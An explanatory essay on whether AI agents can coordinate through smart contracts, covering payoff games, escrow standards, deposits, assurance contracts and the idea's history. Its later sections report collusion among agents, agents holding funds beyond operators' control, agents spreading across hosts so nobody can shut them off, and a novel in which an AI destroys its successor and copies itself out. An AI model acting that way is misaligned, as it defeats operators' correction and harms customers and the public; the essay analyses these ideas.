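# Can AI Agents Act Together Through Smart Contracts?

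## What is a smart contract, and what could AI agents use one for?

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out by fixed rules. A blockchain is a shared record of balances and programs. Many computers maintain it under rules that no single computer controls. Most users of smart contracts have been people and companies, but AI agents are a newer group of users. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions by itself, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. It normally has an operator, the person or company that runs it and can change it or switch it off.

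In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm*, Marino and Juels (2025) describe rapidly growing interest in agents that trade through cryptocurrency. They report that some enthusiasts foresee networks of agents running their own economy without human oversight. Agents with different operators and no reason to trust one another would then have to act together, a problem long recognized in game theory.

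### Why a promise is not enough

Suppose two agents, A and B, work for different companies and rely on the same public data set, which is full of errors. Each can clean half of it (cooperate) or leave the work to the other (defect). The table shows what each agent's company gains, with A's figure first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

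If B cleans its half, A gets 3 by cleaning too and 5 by doing nothing. If B does nothing, A gets 0 by cleaning and 1 by doing nothing. So A does better by defecting, or doing nothing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. If both agents reason this way, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by both cleaning. This is the prisoner's dilemma. The version for larger groups is called the collective action problem. Everyone would gain from a joint effort, but each member gains more by leaving the effort to the others.

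If the agents talk first and both promise to clean, the payoffs stay the same. Each agent still does better by defecting, whether it believes the other's promise (5 instead of 3) or doubts it (1 instead of 0). In trade, the problem is often timing. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) points out that the burdens of cooperating tend to come early and the benefits late, which gives a party that already has what it wanted a reason to stop cooperating.

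People get round this with help from outside the single encounter. A court can order damages, and any amount above 2 outweighs the gain from cheating a partner who kept its word. Repeated dealing can also deter betrayal, because a player who cheats now loses later cooperation. Let *p* be the chance, after each round, that the two will meet again, and suppose that a betrayed partner never cooperates afterwards. Steady cooperation is then worth 3/(1 − *p*) on average, while betrayal is worth 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*), from 5 once and 1 in every later round. Cooperation is worth at least as much as betrayal if *p* is one half or more. Reputation extends the same threat to strangers. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark that puts language-model agents through such games, gives two conditions for this: players can see enough of one another's past conduct, and they are likely to play again, perhaps with other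 partners.

How much of this applies to AI agents is open to dispute. *The Agent Economy* (2026) argues that the legal route fails for them because nobody can sue an agent or compel it to testify, and because a breach of contract has no consequences for it short of termination. That is right about the agent but leaves out the operator, whom a cheated customer can often sue. The legal route does fail where nobody can find the operator, where the sums are too small for a lawsuit, or where no court would uphold the agreement. Reputation has a weakness too, since an agent with a bad reputation may be able to return under a new name. A good reputation also brings larger jobs and payments, and *Tempting the Agent* (2026) observes that this makes a reputable agent more tempting to exploit as well as more valuable to preserve.

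The agents lack a commitment device, which is anything that makes breaking a promise impossible or leaves whoever breaks it worse off, so that others can rely on the promise. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2025) proposes using smart contracts as commitment devices, even between parties who meet only once.

### The parts, from blockchain to oracle

*Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), a report for the US standards institute NIST, explains how a blockchain protects its records. Users submit signed transactions, which the network groups into blocks. Each block contains a hash of the previous one, a short digital fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters even one character. A forger would therefore have to redo every later block and get the rest of the network to adopt the result, which makes the record very hard,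 though not impossible, to change. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) compares a blockchain to a bulletin board where every reader sees the same final list of messages and every valid message eventually appears. The board is public by default. Computing on it is expensive because every validating computer repeats each step, and users pay a fee, called gas, for the work.

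A wallet is an account on a blockchain, and its private key is a secret number that authorises payments from it. Software generates the private key together with a matching public key, then shortens the public key into an address that serves as the account number. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature made with the private key, but nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. No bank has to approve the account. Yaga and colleagues note that users of open networks such as Ethereum can create as many addresses as they like. A discredited agent can therefore easily start again with a new address. Marino and Juels list several toolkits that let agents manage wallets and put contracts on a blockchain, including AgentKit, from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Whoever holds the private key controls the money, whether that is the agent, the operator or both.

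A smart contract is a program that can hold money and pay it out according to rules in its code. Ethereum's beginners' page, *Introduction to smart contracts*, gives the example of a bet. Alice bets Bob ten dollars that she will win a bicycle race. She wins, but Bob accuses her of cheating and refuses to pay. With a smart contract, both could pay ten dollars into the program before the race, and it would send all twenty to the winner, so Bob could not refuse to pay afterwards. Ethereum's developer page, also titled *Introduction to smart contracts*, classes a smart contract as a type of account. Like a person's account, it has an address and a balance, but it runs as programmed and no user controls it. In most cases nobody can delete or change it later. It runs only when somebody sends it a transaction, and every computer that executes it must get the same result.

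Alice's and Bob's twenty dollars are in escrow, which means the money stays locked until a stated condition holds. Lawyers and banks also offer escrow, but here the program replaces the trusted third party. A deposit is a similar arrangement in which a party locks up money and loses it if it breaks its promise. This works only if the deposit is large enough to outweigh what the party could gain by breaking the promise.

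Cryptocurrencies such as Ethereum's ether rise and fall in price, which makes them awkward for paying for a job that takes a month. A stablecoin is a token, usually issued by a company, that aims to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar. Coinbase's *How x402 works*, a guide to a payment standard for websites and software, names the dollar stablecoin USDC as the most common asset used with that standard. Marino and Juels point out that stablecoin programs allow funds to be frozen, so a stablecoin, unlike the blockchain it runs on, has a company in charge.

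The blockchain in the bet example has no record of who won the race. A smart contract can work only with what is on-chain, meaning recorded and executed on the blockchain. Everything else is off-chain. An oracle is a service that reports off-chain facts to a smart contract. In a common design, according to Allen and colleagues, several servers fetch the same data independently, and a fixed rule combines their answers and filters out outliers. Even a well-built oracle can confirm only where a report came from, not whether it is true.

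### One payment, step by step

Suppose an agent working for a machine-tool maker needs a manual translated into English. It finds a translation agent, run by a different operator, that charges 20 USDC. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is a draft Ethereum standard for such jobs, with a client, a provider and an evaluator who decides whether the work is good enough. Under this standard, the payment would work as follows.

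1. The client creates the job on the escrow contract. It enters a description of the work, the addresses of provider and evaluator, and a deadline.
2. Either side enters the price. The client then funds the job and repeats the price as it does so; if the stored figure has changed in the meantime, the transaction fails. If the figures match, the contract moves 20 USDC from the client's wallet into escrow.
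3. The provider translates the manual off-chain and submits a reference to the result, for example its hash. The text itself stays off the blockchain.
4. The evaluator reads the translation and sends one of two commands. One releases the money to the provider, minus a platform fee if there is one. The other returns it to the client.
5. If the evaluator has sent neither by the deadline, anyone may trigger a refund to the client.

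The client cannot take its money back alone between funding and the deadline, so the provider can start work without worrying that the client will withdraw the budget. But the provider is paid only if the evaluator approves. If the evaluator never responds, the provider isn't paid, even if the translation is good. *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure* (2026) reports tests in which the standard's reference escrow still accepted an approval after the deadline, as long as nobody had yet claimed the refund. Whichever transaction reaches the blockchain first, the approval or the refund claim, then decides who gets the money.

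The Agent Commerce Protocol, a system in use, moves money along much the same path. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) traces the client's payment into one escrow contract shared by all jobs and then, in a separate transfer, to the provider, minus platform and evaluator fees.

Agents can also pay without escrow, which is simpler for small purchases. In the x402 flow Coinbase describes, the client asks a server for something, the server replies with a price, and the client signs a payment and asks again. A go-between, called the facilitator, checks the payment. The server does the work, the facilitator settles the payment on the blockchain, and the server hands over the result. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that supports the standard, explains that the client needs only a wallet and that the facilitator never holds the money. But the money moves before the client sees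 what it bought. *RAILS* (2026) cites earlier research for the general point that a final payment does not prove the seller delivered.

Escrow closes that gap by letting the evaluator decide, but it then depends on the evaluator being honest. *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes several attacks in which a provider can bribe the evaluator off-chain or one party can secretly control both the provider and the evaluator. The draft standard also lets the client act as its own evaluator, which saves a fee but forces the provider to trust the client to decide fairly.

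A third possibility is to make the evaluator a program. *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure* tested this with a job that required computing the hash of a document. A contract recomputed the hash on-chain before it accepted or rejected the answer. An ordinary approval used about 82,000 units of gas, while the automatic check used between 248,000 and 1.7 million, roughly three to twenty-one times as much. *The Agent Economy* calls the smart contract agreement, escrow agent and court in one, which is a reasonable description for work of this type. It does not fit a job like translation, because no short program can check whether a translation reads well.

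### Three uses

The most straightforward use is trade between agents that do not trust each other, as in the manual example. Each side puts something at risk only when the other does, and neither needs to know who controls the other's address.

A smart contract can also hold a common fund for a group. For example, ten agents could each pay 100 USDC into a contract that releases money only when six of them approve a payment, and never more than 50 USDC a week. No single agent could then take the balance. Groups of people already work this way in decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, which use smart contracts to manage their money and votes. Allen and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which members vote in proportion to the tokens they hold. This protects the fund from a single thief, but does little to stop a majority from taking the money, or someone who buys enough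 tokens to outvote everyone else.

The third use is a pledge that binds only if enough others join and is otherwise refunded, which economists call an assurance contract. It directly changes the payoffs in the payoff table. If cleaning the data set costs 100 USDC and ten agents would benefit, each can lock 10 USDC on the condition that all ten do. Gudmundsson and Hougaard sketch a more flexible version. Each party deploys a contract that fixes what it will contribute for every possible contribution by the others, and locks a deposit that caps its share. A coordinating contract then looks for a set of contributions that satisfies all these rules, makes the payments and returns any unused deposits.

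In the two-agent case, if both agents commit to "I contribute if and only if you do", one can no longer get 5 while the other gets 0. They can only get 3 each or 1 each, and both prefer 3. It matters that each commitment depends on what the other agent does. According to *CoopEval*, economists have shown that side payments do not bring about cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma when each player commits to them on its own.

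### Cooperation, collusion and what contracts would need

The payoff table shows what each player gets, but not where it comes from or whether anyone else loses. When agents cooperate on the data set, the 3 each receives comes from better data, and nobody loses. If the players are two shops' pricing agents and "cooperate" means "keep the price high", the 3 each receives comes from customers paying more. Collusion here means cooperation among agents that harms the people they work for or the public. The pricing agents harm the public, though their operators may welcome it. A provider and an evaluator that split the fee for a worthless translation harm the evaluator's client.

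The code could be the same in every case. An escrow that punishes an agent for leaving its half of the data dirty could, with other inputs, punish a shop for cutting its prices. So whatever makes contracts useful for honest trade is also on offer to colluders, and both would depend on the same machinery. For smart contracts to carry collective action by AI agents, of either sort, four conditions would have to hold:

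1. The terms are enforceable. The contract can establish, from data that reach it, whether each party did what it promised, and it holds enough of each party's money to make a breach hurt.
2. The agents have money of their own. For errands that an operator approves, the operator's money will do. For anything an operator would forbid, the agents need funds and private keys that the operator does not control.
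3. The arrangement can withstand people who want to stop it, including operators, stablecoin issuers and governments.
4. Contracts have an advantage over other routes, such as an ordinary payment company, a legal agreement between the operators, or coordination with no device at all. For everyday agent payments, Allen and colleagues ask the cryptocurrency industry to demonstrate such an advantage in figures, and not only that the payments are feasible.

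## Where does the idea of software that owns money and signs contracts come from?

The proposal that software should own and trade with money is about twenty years older than the first blockchain. Early proponents wanted to share out computer time and make business contracts cheaper to enforce. The idea that AIs might use the same tools to act together came later, mostly in essays, forum discussions and fiction.

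### Programs that trade

In *Markets and Computation* (1988), Mark Miller and Eric Drexler proposed running large computer systems as markets, an approach they called agoric, from the Greek word for a marketplace. The traders would be "objects", pieces of software of any size from a small routine to a whole database. Machine owners would charge objects for storage and processor time. An object would pass these costs on to the object or person it served and could add a royalty for its author. An object that couldn't pay its rent because nobody wanted it would lose its place in memory. Prices would show which uses of a scarce resource were worth most, something that is hard for a central scheduler to work out in a large system.

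Miller and Drexler thought such a market would have one advantage over human markets: a computer system can make some violations impossible, while a legal system can only punish people who break a rule. For example, if the operating system gives one object no way to alter another's contents, no penalty is needed. Much of the later argument for smart contracts relies on the same point.

This advantage held only within one computer, where the system itself could supply a currency. Between computers whose owners distrusted each other, nobody had yet found a secure way to transfer money without a third computer that both owners trusted to act as a bank. Because a bad reputation is easy to shed, Miller and Drexler wanted trust among strangers to rest on good reputations, which newcomers lack. They suggested that a newcomer could post a cash bond, an early form of the deposit, and lose it for poor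 work. The bond also required third parties, one to hold it and one to judge the work.

Miller and Drexler's objects could also spend money outside the computer. If memory inside the system stayed more expensive than new memory in shops, an object might lease a room, buy hardware and rent it out at a profit. It might also hire people to solve problems that needed human knowledge. Miller and Drexler expected human customers to decide which objects prospered. They did not intend the objects to escape human control, and they saw no moral case for giving simple programs freedom.

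In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if markets are so efficient. He answered that advertising, negotiating, keeping accounts and establishing trust all cost something, and that colleagues inside a firm can skip much of this. *Markets and Computation* applies the same reasoning to software, proposing that small objects would group into "firms" and trade only with outsiders. So even in the earliest version of the idea, programs that already shared a purpose had little use for contracts with one another.

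### Contracts that resist being broken

Nick Szabo coined the term "smart contract". *Smart Contracts* (Szabo, 1996) defines one as a set of promises in digital form, together with the protocols the parties use to carry them out. Szabo wanted to build the terms into hardware and software so that breaking them would be expensive. His example of a primitive ancestor was the vending machine, which takes coins and hands over goods and change without any need for trust. The machine is safe only while it holds less money than it would cost to break in. The same limit applies to a contract on a blockchain, since a larger balance justifies a more expensive attack.

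Szabo's more ambitious example was a car bought on credit. If the borrower stopped paying, a program would give the bank control of the car's digital keys, so the bank would not have to send anyone to repossess it. Szabo recognized that the program would need exceptions, and someone would have to think of each one in advance. The program should not disable a car travelling at 75 miles an hour, it should allow for hardship, and it should provably end the bank's claim after the last payment.

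These contracts were for people and companies. Szabo wrote that "No use of artificial intelligence is implied", although he expected people to act through software agents and smart cards. He evidently knew of the agoric work, since his references include the Agorics website.

He still expected contracts to need third parties. In his view, a good contract lets each side see whether the other is performing and prove a breach to an arbitrator, while revealing to outsiders no more than they need to know. The last two aims conflict, because an arbitrator needs to see the details to judge a dispute. A common compromise was to reveal them only if a dispute arose. This works for two companies with trade secrets but less well for a cartel, because any arbitrator it calls on could later be a witness against it.

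The term "smart contract" has since narrowed. Szabo's use of it covered a car lock that needed no blockchain, but *Smart contracts*, an entry in the journal *Internet Policy Review*, defines a smart contract as code deployed in a blockchain environment.

### Programs that pay their own rent

Miller and Drexler had no way to move money between computers without relying on a bank or on trust between the parties. Bitcoin, which began in 2009, provided one. The network doesn't check whether the holder of a private key is a person, so a program could earn money and pay for the computer it runs on.

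Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2014) described such software in *DAOs, DACs, DAs and More*, before Ethereum launched. He imagined a cloud computing service that starts on one rented server, sells computing to customers, spends the profit on more servers and installs copies of itself there. The simplest version could rent only from a fixed list of companies. A better one would find new hosting companies through a search engine. Later versions would improve their own software and eventually find other industries to enter. Buterin called such a program an autonomous agent because it could keep running even if no human knew it existed. The only example he could give at the time was the computer virus, which spreads without earning anything.

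He considered autonomous agents among the hardest things to create, because their surroundings are hostile. A dishonest hosting company could look for every copy of the agent on its machines and replace it with one that cheats. The agent would have to detect the altered copies and cut them off. Owning money doesn't solve this problem, since a host that can read the agent's memory may also be able to copy its private key. In 1988, Miller and Drexler had outlined a defence, a sealed "opaque box" with sensors that erases its secrets if anyone tries to open it. The closest modern equivalent is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can certify which program it runs and hide that program's data.

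Buterin wrote mainly about the decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), which he distinguished from the autonomous agent by the role of people. In a DAO, software makes the decisions, and the organisation uses its own assets to pay people for work the software cannot do. If members make the decisions and code only records and enforces them, the organisation is, in his terms, decentralised but not autonomous.

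He admitted that the boundary is hard to draw, because whoever controls a program's information largely controls the program. In his example, the suppliers of a DAO's data conspire to feed it false information so that it sends all its money to a certain address, supposedly to buy ten years of computing power. His test was whether collusion counts as a fault in the system or as its normal way of deciding. Even Bitcoin had once fallen short by this test. In 2013, two versions of its software disagreed about whether a block was valid, and the ledger split into two branches. The operators of the mining pools, groups of computers that add blocks to the ledger, met in an online chat and agreed to back one branch, which overtook the other after six hours. Users accepted the result, although a few people had deliberately chosen it.

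### Buterin's argument about superrationality

A company that publishes its rules on a blockchain lets competitors see what it plans to do. Buterin (2015), in *Superrationality and DAOs*, asks why any organisation would accept this disadvantage. Before answering, he warns that the ideas are "crazy" and that he doesn't necessarily think they are more likely to be right than wrong.

The answer starts from superrationality, the idea that players who reason alike will choose alike, so each can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma and expect the other to do the same. Buterin sees something similar among humans and draws on an argument by the economist David Friedman to explain it. Friedman argues that a dishonest person who wants to seem honest has to work out what to do and, at the same time, how an honest person would look and sound while doing it. Few people manage this well, so their character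 shows. Buterin calls humans "leaky" agents who constantly give away parts of their source code.

This allows a new strategy. A player first tries to find out whether the other player is "virtuous", meaning that it follows this same strategy. It then cooperates with virtuous players and defects against the rest, which keeps cheats from exploiting it. Buterin concludes that virtuous players always do at least as well as others and often better, so even a selfish player has reason to become one.

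That conclusion requires players to read each other perfectly. With the payoffs from the data-cleaning example, two virtuous agents average 2.89 each if each reading is right nine times out of ten, independently of the other. This is close to the 3 of full cooperation. An agent that always defects averages 1.4 against a virtuous one, which averages 0.9, slightly less than the 1 that another defector would get in its place. Virtue therefore does better than defection if more than about 6 percent of an agent's partners are virtuous. If readings are right only six times in ten, defection does better even when every partner is virtuous, averaging 2.6 against 2.44 for virtue.

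Buterin argues that modern organisations have made this harder. A company's marketing department can present a friendly face without knowing what the production department is doing. People are also harder to read online than in person. A DAO would reverse the trend because its decision-making rules are completely public. Its designers can also tie it to one goal regardless of who joins, so it cannot cheat even if its members want to. Other organisations could check this before dealing with it. Those that stayed closed would miss the benefits of what Buterin calls a "circle of trust".

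In this argument, the contract works mainly by letting partners read a player's code and see beforehand that the player will not defect, rather than by making the player regret defecting, as a deposit does. The blockchain also assures partners that the code they read is the code that will run. A company that published its internal rulebook could not prove that it would follow it.

Buterin says that public goods problems "may unfortunately be outside the scope", because the strategy works by shutting out those who refuse to open up, and nobody can be shut out of a public good such as clean air. He thought the strategy better suited to cases where one side knows more than the other, as when a seller hides a product's poor quality.

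Buterin's distinction between two types of DAO raises another difficulty. A type I DAO, such as one that runs a gambling service or a stablecoin, can do little except adjust a few of its own settings. Partners can predict what it will do, but it depends on outsiders for upgrades, and the outsiders' intentions are not public. A type II DAO can make any decision, either through votes or through futarchy, in which prediction markets pick the policy expected to do best on an agreed measure. Buterin expected type II DAOs to cooperate with one another. But the more freely a DAO can decide, the less partners can predict its decisions from its code. If members vote on everything, partners can learn from the code how the DAO counts votes, but not how members will vote. An AI agent with a wallet has the same weakness, since anyone can read the contract it signs but not the model that decides whether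 to sign the next one.

*Decentralized autonomous organizations need a rethink, Ethereum co-founder says* (2026) reports Buterin's view that most DAOs have design flaws and have strayed from their original purpose. He now wants DAOs to handle critical functions such as settling disputes and maintaining data, with AI helping to improve their decisions.

### Would a blockchain slow an AI down?

Three weeks before the superrationality essay, Buterin advised cryptocurrency developers to "reach out to LessWrong more" (*Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin mentions LessWrong*). LessWrong is an online forum about reasoning and the risks of AI, and its readers soon discussed the essay. One thought an advanced DAO could plausibly be the starting point for an AI that improves itself beyond anyone's control. Another replied that running on a blockchain would slow it down. This reader also argued that a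 DAO would make decisions by votes or prediction markets, as existing organisations can, and that few people expect organisations such as banks to become superintelligent.

The first reader answered that a DAO could run its computations on a fast computer outside the blockchain and check the results with a cryptographic proof, which takes far less work to verify than the original computation. The on-chain part would then only check results and move money.

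The first reader had the better argument on speed. The translation agents described earlier work off-chain and use the blockchain only for payment, so a delay of a few seconds hardly affects them. But the proof guarantees less than the answer suggests. It can show that a computer ran a given program correctly, but not that the program gives good advice or serves the DAO's interests. The objection about votes and markets also holds wherever people still make the decisions.

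Within a week, on the same forum, *The P + epsilon Attack* (DanielVarga, 2015) described a harmful use of commitment. An attacker wants to steal 25 bitcoins from everyone in a system and needs their help to do it. The attacker promises each helper 25.01 bitcoins, payable only if the attack fails. Each participant then does better by helping, whatever the others do, so they all help, the attack succeeds and the attacker owes nothing. A smart contract holding the money could make this promise credible, even though nobody would believe it from a stranger. Buterin's essay had presented binding commitments as a way for honest parties to find each other, but this one leads a group to act against its own interest.

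### Cryptoeconomics and AI safety

A year and a half later, Buterin (2016) compared AI safety with cryptoeconomics, the design of systems that use cryptography and financial incentives to keep their participants honest. He argued in *Why Cryptoeconomics and X-Risk Researchers Should Listen to Each Other More* that the two fields share a basic problem, which is how to control something clever and unpredictable with something simple that is hard to change once it exists.

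In AI safety, the simple thing is the goal that designers give the system. If they tell a superintelligent AI to cure cancer, it may conclude that killing everyone is the most reliable way. If they forbid killing, it may freeze everyone instead. In cryptoeconomics, the simple thing is a fixed algorithm that has to keep people honest when they're free to bribe, conspire and look for loopholes. In Buterin's comparison, AI safety needs agents with an IQ of 150 to control agents with an IQ of 6,000, while cryptoeconomics has agents with an IQ of 5 controlling agents with an IQ of 150.

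He had a recent failure in mind. The DAO, an investment fund run by smart contracts, had just lost control of much of its money because its code for splitting the fund allowed something its authors had not intended. The remedies he listed were meant for DAOs, but he thought AI researchers could learn from them:

- Curators can have enough power to rescue a DAO from an attack, but too little to do serious damage themselves. The DAO already had curators of some kind: DuPont (2017) records that its community appointed twelve, Buterin among them.
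- Compulsory delays give people time to react. A rescue of The DAO's money was possible only because its rules made every action wait.
- Formal verification, the use of programs to prove facts about other programs, can guarantee limited properties. It could show, for instance, that a certain action takes at least seven days, or that curators can block it for 48 hours. It cannot prove that a program is honest in general.
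- Several teams can build the same part independently, so that one team's mistake doesn't spread through the whole system.

The comparison is most convincing for mistakes in code, where a delay gives people time to work out what went wrong. It is weaker for deliberate evasion by a system much cleverer than its overseers, because a seven-day delay is little use to curators who can't tell that an action is harmful. Cryptoeconomic designs also tend to rely on participants having separate interests. Buterin conceded in 2014 that DAOs are open to attack when enough members collude, and a thousand copies of one AI model might behave like one participant with a thousand votes.

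Buterin also thought DAO designers could borrow from theories of superrational decision-making, in which an agent commits to code that treats other agents running the same code more favourably. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization*, another entry in *Internet Policy Review*, notes that The DAO was short-lived but inspired a series of successors, including MolochDAO, MetaCartel and several platforms that help people set up DAOs.

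### What fiction adds

Stories and thought experiments suggest what a deal involving AIs would need, though they are not evidence that AIs will make deals. In his 2015 essay, Buterin retells a version of the prisoner's dilemma by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Four billion people have a fatal disease that only a certain substance can cure. An AI from another universe values only paperclips and wants the substance to make them. The two sides meet only once. If both cooperate, two billion people live and the AI gains two paperclips. If both defect, one billion people live and the AI gains one paperclip. If only one side defects, it gets three billion lives or three paperclips, and the other side gets nothing.

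In this story, the humans and the AI share no court, future or values. Buterin remarks that they could still sign a contract if a god had absolute power over both universes and cared only about whether agreements were kept. That assumption removes every practical problem, since such a god would see each breach and could prevent it. A smart contract controls only the assets it holds, so it couldn't stop either side from seizing the substance. It could hold a deposit, but losing money would deter this AI only if money could buy it paperclips. The story suggests, as a hypothesis, that a contract between agents with very different goals works only if it can take away something each of them values.

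Another fictional deal is enforced by the agents' own source code instead of a god. In a short story by the writer Scott Alexander, as Buterin describes it, two agents perform a "values handshake", in which both commit to pursuing the average of their original goals. Afterwards neither has a reason to betray the other, because their goals are the same. For this to work, each must be able to read the other's code, know that it is the code actually running, and trust that nobody will quietly change it back. Buterin claimed that DAOs governed by futarchy could already do this, though he named none that had. The claim is reasonable, since a DAO's goal can be an explicit measure in a public contract. For example, a fund for planting trees and a fund for cleaning rivers could both adopt a target that gives the two goals equal weight. A present-day AI model's goals are not written in code that a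 partner could inspect, so the handshake would need some other proof of what those goals are.

The old idea of a program that pays for its own hosting has also returned. Blockworks' *Crypto's final use case*, a cryptocurrency newsletter, begins with the novel *Ancillary Justice*, in which AIs that run space stations choose freedom when a human with access to their code offers it. The newsletter then considers what would happen if today's agents, some of which hold keys to cryptocurrency wallets, paid for hosting in so many places that nobody could turn them off. The agents in this scenario only buy services and have no contracts with one another. The newsletter leaves open whether they want independence or merely imitate people who talk about it. It also assumes that the agents have a steady income, that hosts will sell to a runaway program, and that operators won't take the money back first.

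*Agent 002* (Growiec, 2025) is a useful contrast because its story involves no contracts or digital money. The narrator is an AI that thinks in hundreds of thousands of parallel threads. When it learns that its developer is training a successor, it destroys the successor, copies itself to servers around the world and sabotages the training of rival models. Its threads cooperate without enforcement because they share its goals. It fears that its rivals want something different and never tries to bargain with them. Growiec assumes that the copies remain loyal and that the sabotage works. If the copies came to have different goals, or if the rivals proved too strong to sabotage, the AI would have a reason to negotiate and would need a way to enforce any agreement.

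## How can a contract make cooperation pay?

In the data-cleaning example, the agents get 3 each if both clean and 1 each if neither does, but each gains by leaving the work to the other. A contract can lead both to clean only if it changes these payoffs or removes the option of doing nothing. The simplest method is to penalize defection.

### Deposits

Suppose each agent locks a deposit *d* in a smart contract, and the contract destroys the deposit if its data indicate that the owner defected. The data can be wrong. Let *p* now be the chance that a defector loses its deposit, and *q* the chance that an agent that cooperated loses its deposit anyway. Agent A can then expect these payoffs:

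| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3 − *qd* | 0 − *qd* |
| A defects | 5 − *pd* | 1 − *pd* |

If B cooperates, A does at least as well by cooperating when 3 − *qd* ≥ 5 − *pd*, which rearranges to

*d* ≥ 2/(*p* − *q*).

The 2 is what A gains by defecting when B cooperates, and *p* − *q* is how much more likely an agent is to lose the deposit if it defects than if it cooperates. If B defects, A gives up only 1 by cooperating, so a deposit of 1/(*p* − *q*) is enough. A deposit that meets the first condition therefore makes cooperation the better choice whatever B does. With a deposit between the two values, A would want to do the opposite of whatever B does, and each agent would try to be the one that defects.

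The contract's mistakes reduce the expected payoff of agents that cooperate. When both cooperate, each can expect 3 − *qd*, so a larger deposit lowers this payoff whenever *q* is above zero. The table gives the smallest sufficient deposit for several levels of accuracy.

| Chance of catching a defector (*p*) | Chance of punishing a cooperator (*q*) | Smallest deposit | Cooperator's expected payoff |
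|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | about 2.9 | about 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 20 | 1 |

In the last row, the contract catches one defector in five and wrongly punishes one cooperator in ten. Each agent has to lock up 20 and loses it a tenth of the time, an average loss of 2, which leaves 1, the same as with no contract. With these payoffs, a deposit contract is worth having only if *p* is more than twice *q*. A low *p* does less harm on its own because a larger deposit makes up for it, as the fourth row shows. But an agent can't use locked money for anything else, and a poor agent may not have 10 to lock.

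The formula also assumes that everyone knows the gain from cheating. If that gain is *g* instead of 2, the deposit has to be at least *g*/(*p* − *q*). Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, warn that penalties after the fact are insufficient when rare payoffs are very large, and cite a case in which someone exploited such an imbalance and caused a loss of 20 million dollars. If cheating gains an agent 2 on most jobs but 200 on one in a thousand, then with the accuracy in the table's second row, the ordinary jobs need a deposit of 2.9 and the exceptional one needs 286. Agents then have to either lock up about 100 times the necessary deposit on almost every job or go without protection on the job where it matters most.

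The contract could pay a forfeited deposit to the partner instead of destroying it. Two honest agents would then break even on average, since each would receive the other's wrongly forfeited deposits as often as it lost its own. But each agent would also profit from a false finding against the other, which would give it a reason to bribe or mislead whoever supplies the data.

Another way to protect honest agents from oracle errors is to consult the oracle only when somebody complains. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, analyse an escrow in which the buyer pays the price *x* into the contract and the seller delivers off-chain. If the buyer accepts the delivery, the contract pays the seller. If the buyer disputes it, the buyer adds a deposit, and the seller either gives in or matches the deposit. If the seller matches it, the oracle decides,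 and the loser forfeits its deposit. When the deposit equals the price and the oracle's error rate γ is below one half, each side gains at least *x*(1 − 2γ) more by being honest than by deviating. For a sale at 20 USDC and an oracle that errs one time in ten, that is at least 16 USDC.

This is the deposit formula in another form. An oracle that errs equally often in both directions has *p* = 1 − γ and *q* = γ, so *p* − *q* = 1 − 2γ. Here, however, two honest parties never use the oracle, so its mistakes cost them nothing. The method requires a buyer who can tell good work from bad.

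Neither agent will want to lock its deposit first. If A is bound to cooperate and B is not, B defects and gets 5. The contract therefore has to return A's deposit unless B's arrives too, so that both agents are bound or neither is.

### Pledges that bind only together

An assurance contract applies the same condition to a larger group. Suppose a project costs 50 and is worth 8 to each of ten agents. The total benefit is 80, but no agent would pay 50 for a benefit of 8. The agents could each send 5 to a common account, but those who paid first could lose their money if the others didn't pay. An assurance contract instead collects pledges of 5, funds the project if all ten arrive, and otherwise refunds everyone.

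If the other nine pledge, the tenth gets 8 − 5 = 3 by pledging and 0 by staying out. If any of the others stays out, the tenth gets 0 either way. Pledging can therefore bring a gain of 3 but never a loss.

*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) explains why this works with the example of a town that needs a dike against a flood. An inhabitant may refuse to help because he expects the others to finish the dike without him, or because he fears wasting his effort on a dike that never gets high enough. This fear can hold back even people who would never knowingly free-ride. The refund removes the fear, and requiring everyone to pledge removes the chance to free-ride.

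The project can still fail, since a single refusal stops it. If two or more of the ten agents stay out, none of them can save it by joining alone, so none has a reason to change its mind. Among ten agents there are 1,013 stable combinations of this kind and only one in which the project goes ahead. Pledging on a blockchain also costs gas, and Tabarrok adds that even a small cost of pledging makes pessimism a bigger problem, because an agent that expects failure then loses by taking part.

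Free-riding returns when the contract can succeed without everyone. Suppose twelve agents benefit from the project, but it still needs only ten pledges. An agent that expects ten others to pledge gets 8 by staying out and only 3 by joining. Each would like to be one of the two that don't pay, but if three stay out, the project fails. Any outcome with exactly ten pledges is stable, but the contract doesn't determine which ten agents pledge. Suppose instead that all twelve pledge at random with the same probability, and that everyone who pledged pays if the project goes ahead. At a probability of about 71 percent, no agent gains by changing its own, and the project succeeds only about 28 percent of the time.

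Tabarrok's dominant assurance contract counters pessimism by paying pledgers a bonus if the drive fails. Suppose an entrepreneur asks the original ten agents for 6 each and promises each pledger 1 if fewer than ten pledge. An agent that refuses gets 0, while one that pledges gets 2 if the other nine pledge and 1 if they don't. Pledging is better in both cases, so all ten pledge, and the entrepreneur keeps a profit of 10 without paying the bonus. Tabarrok expects competition among entrepreneurs to push the price down towards 5.

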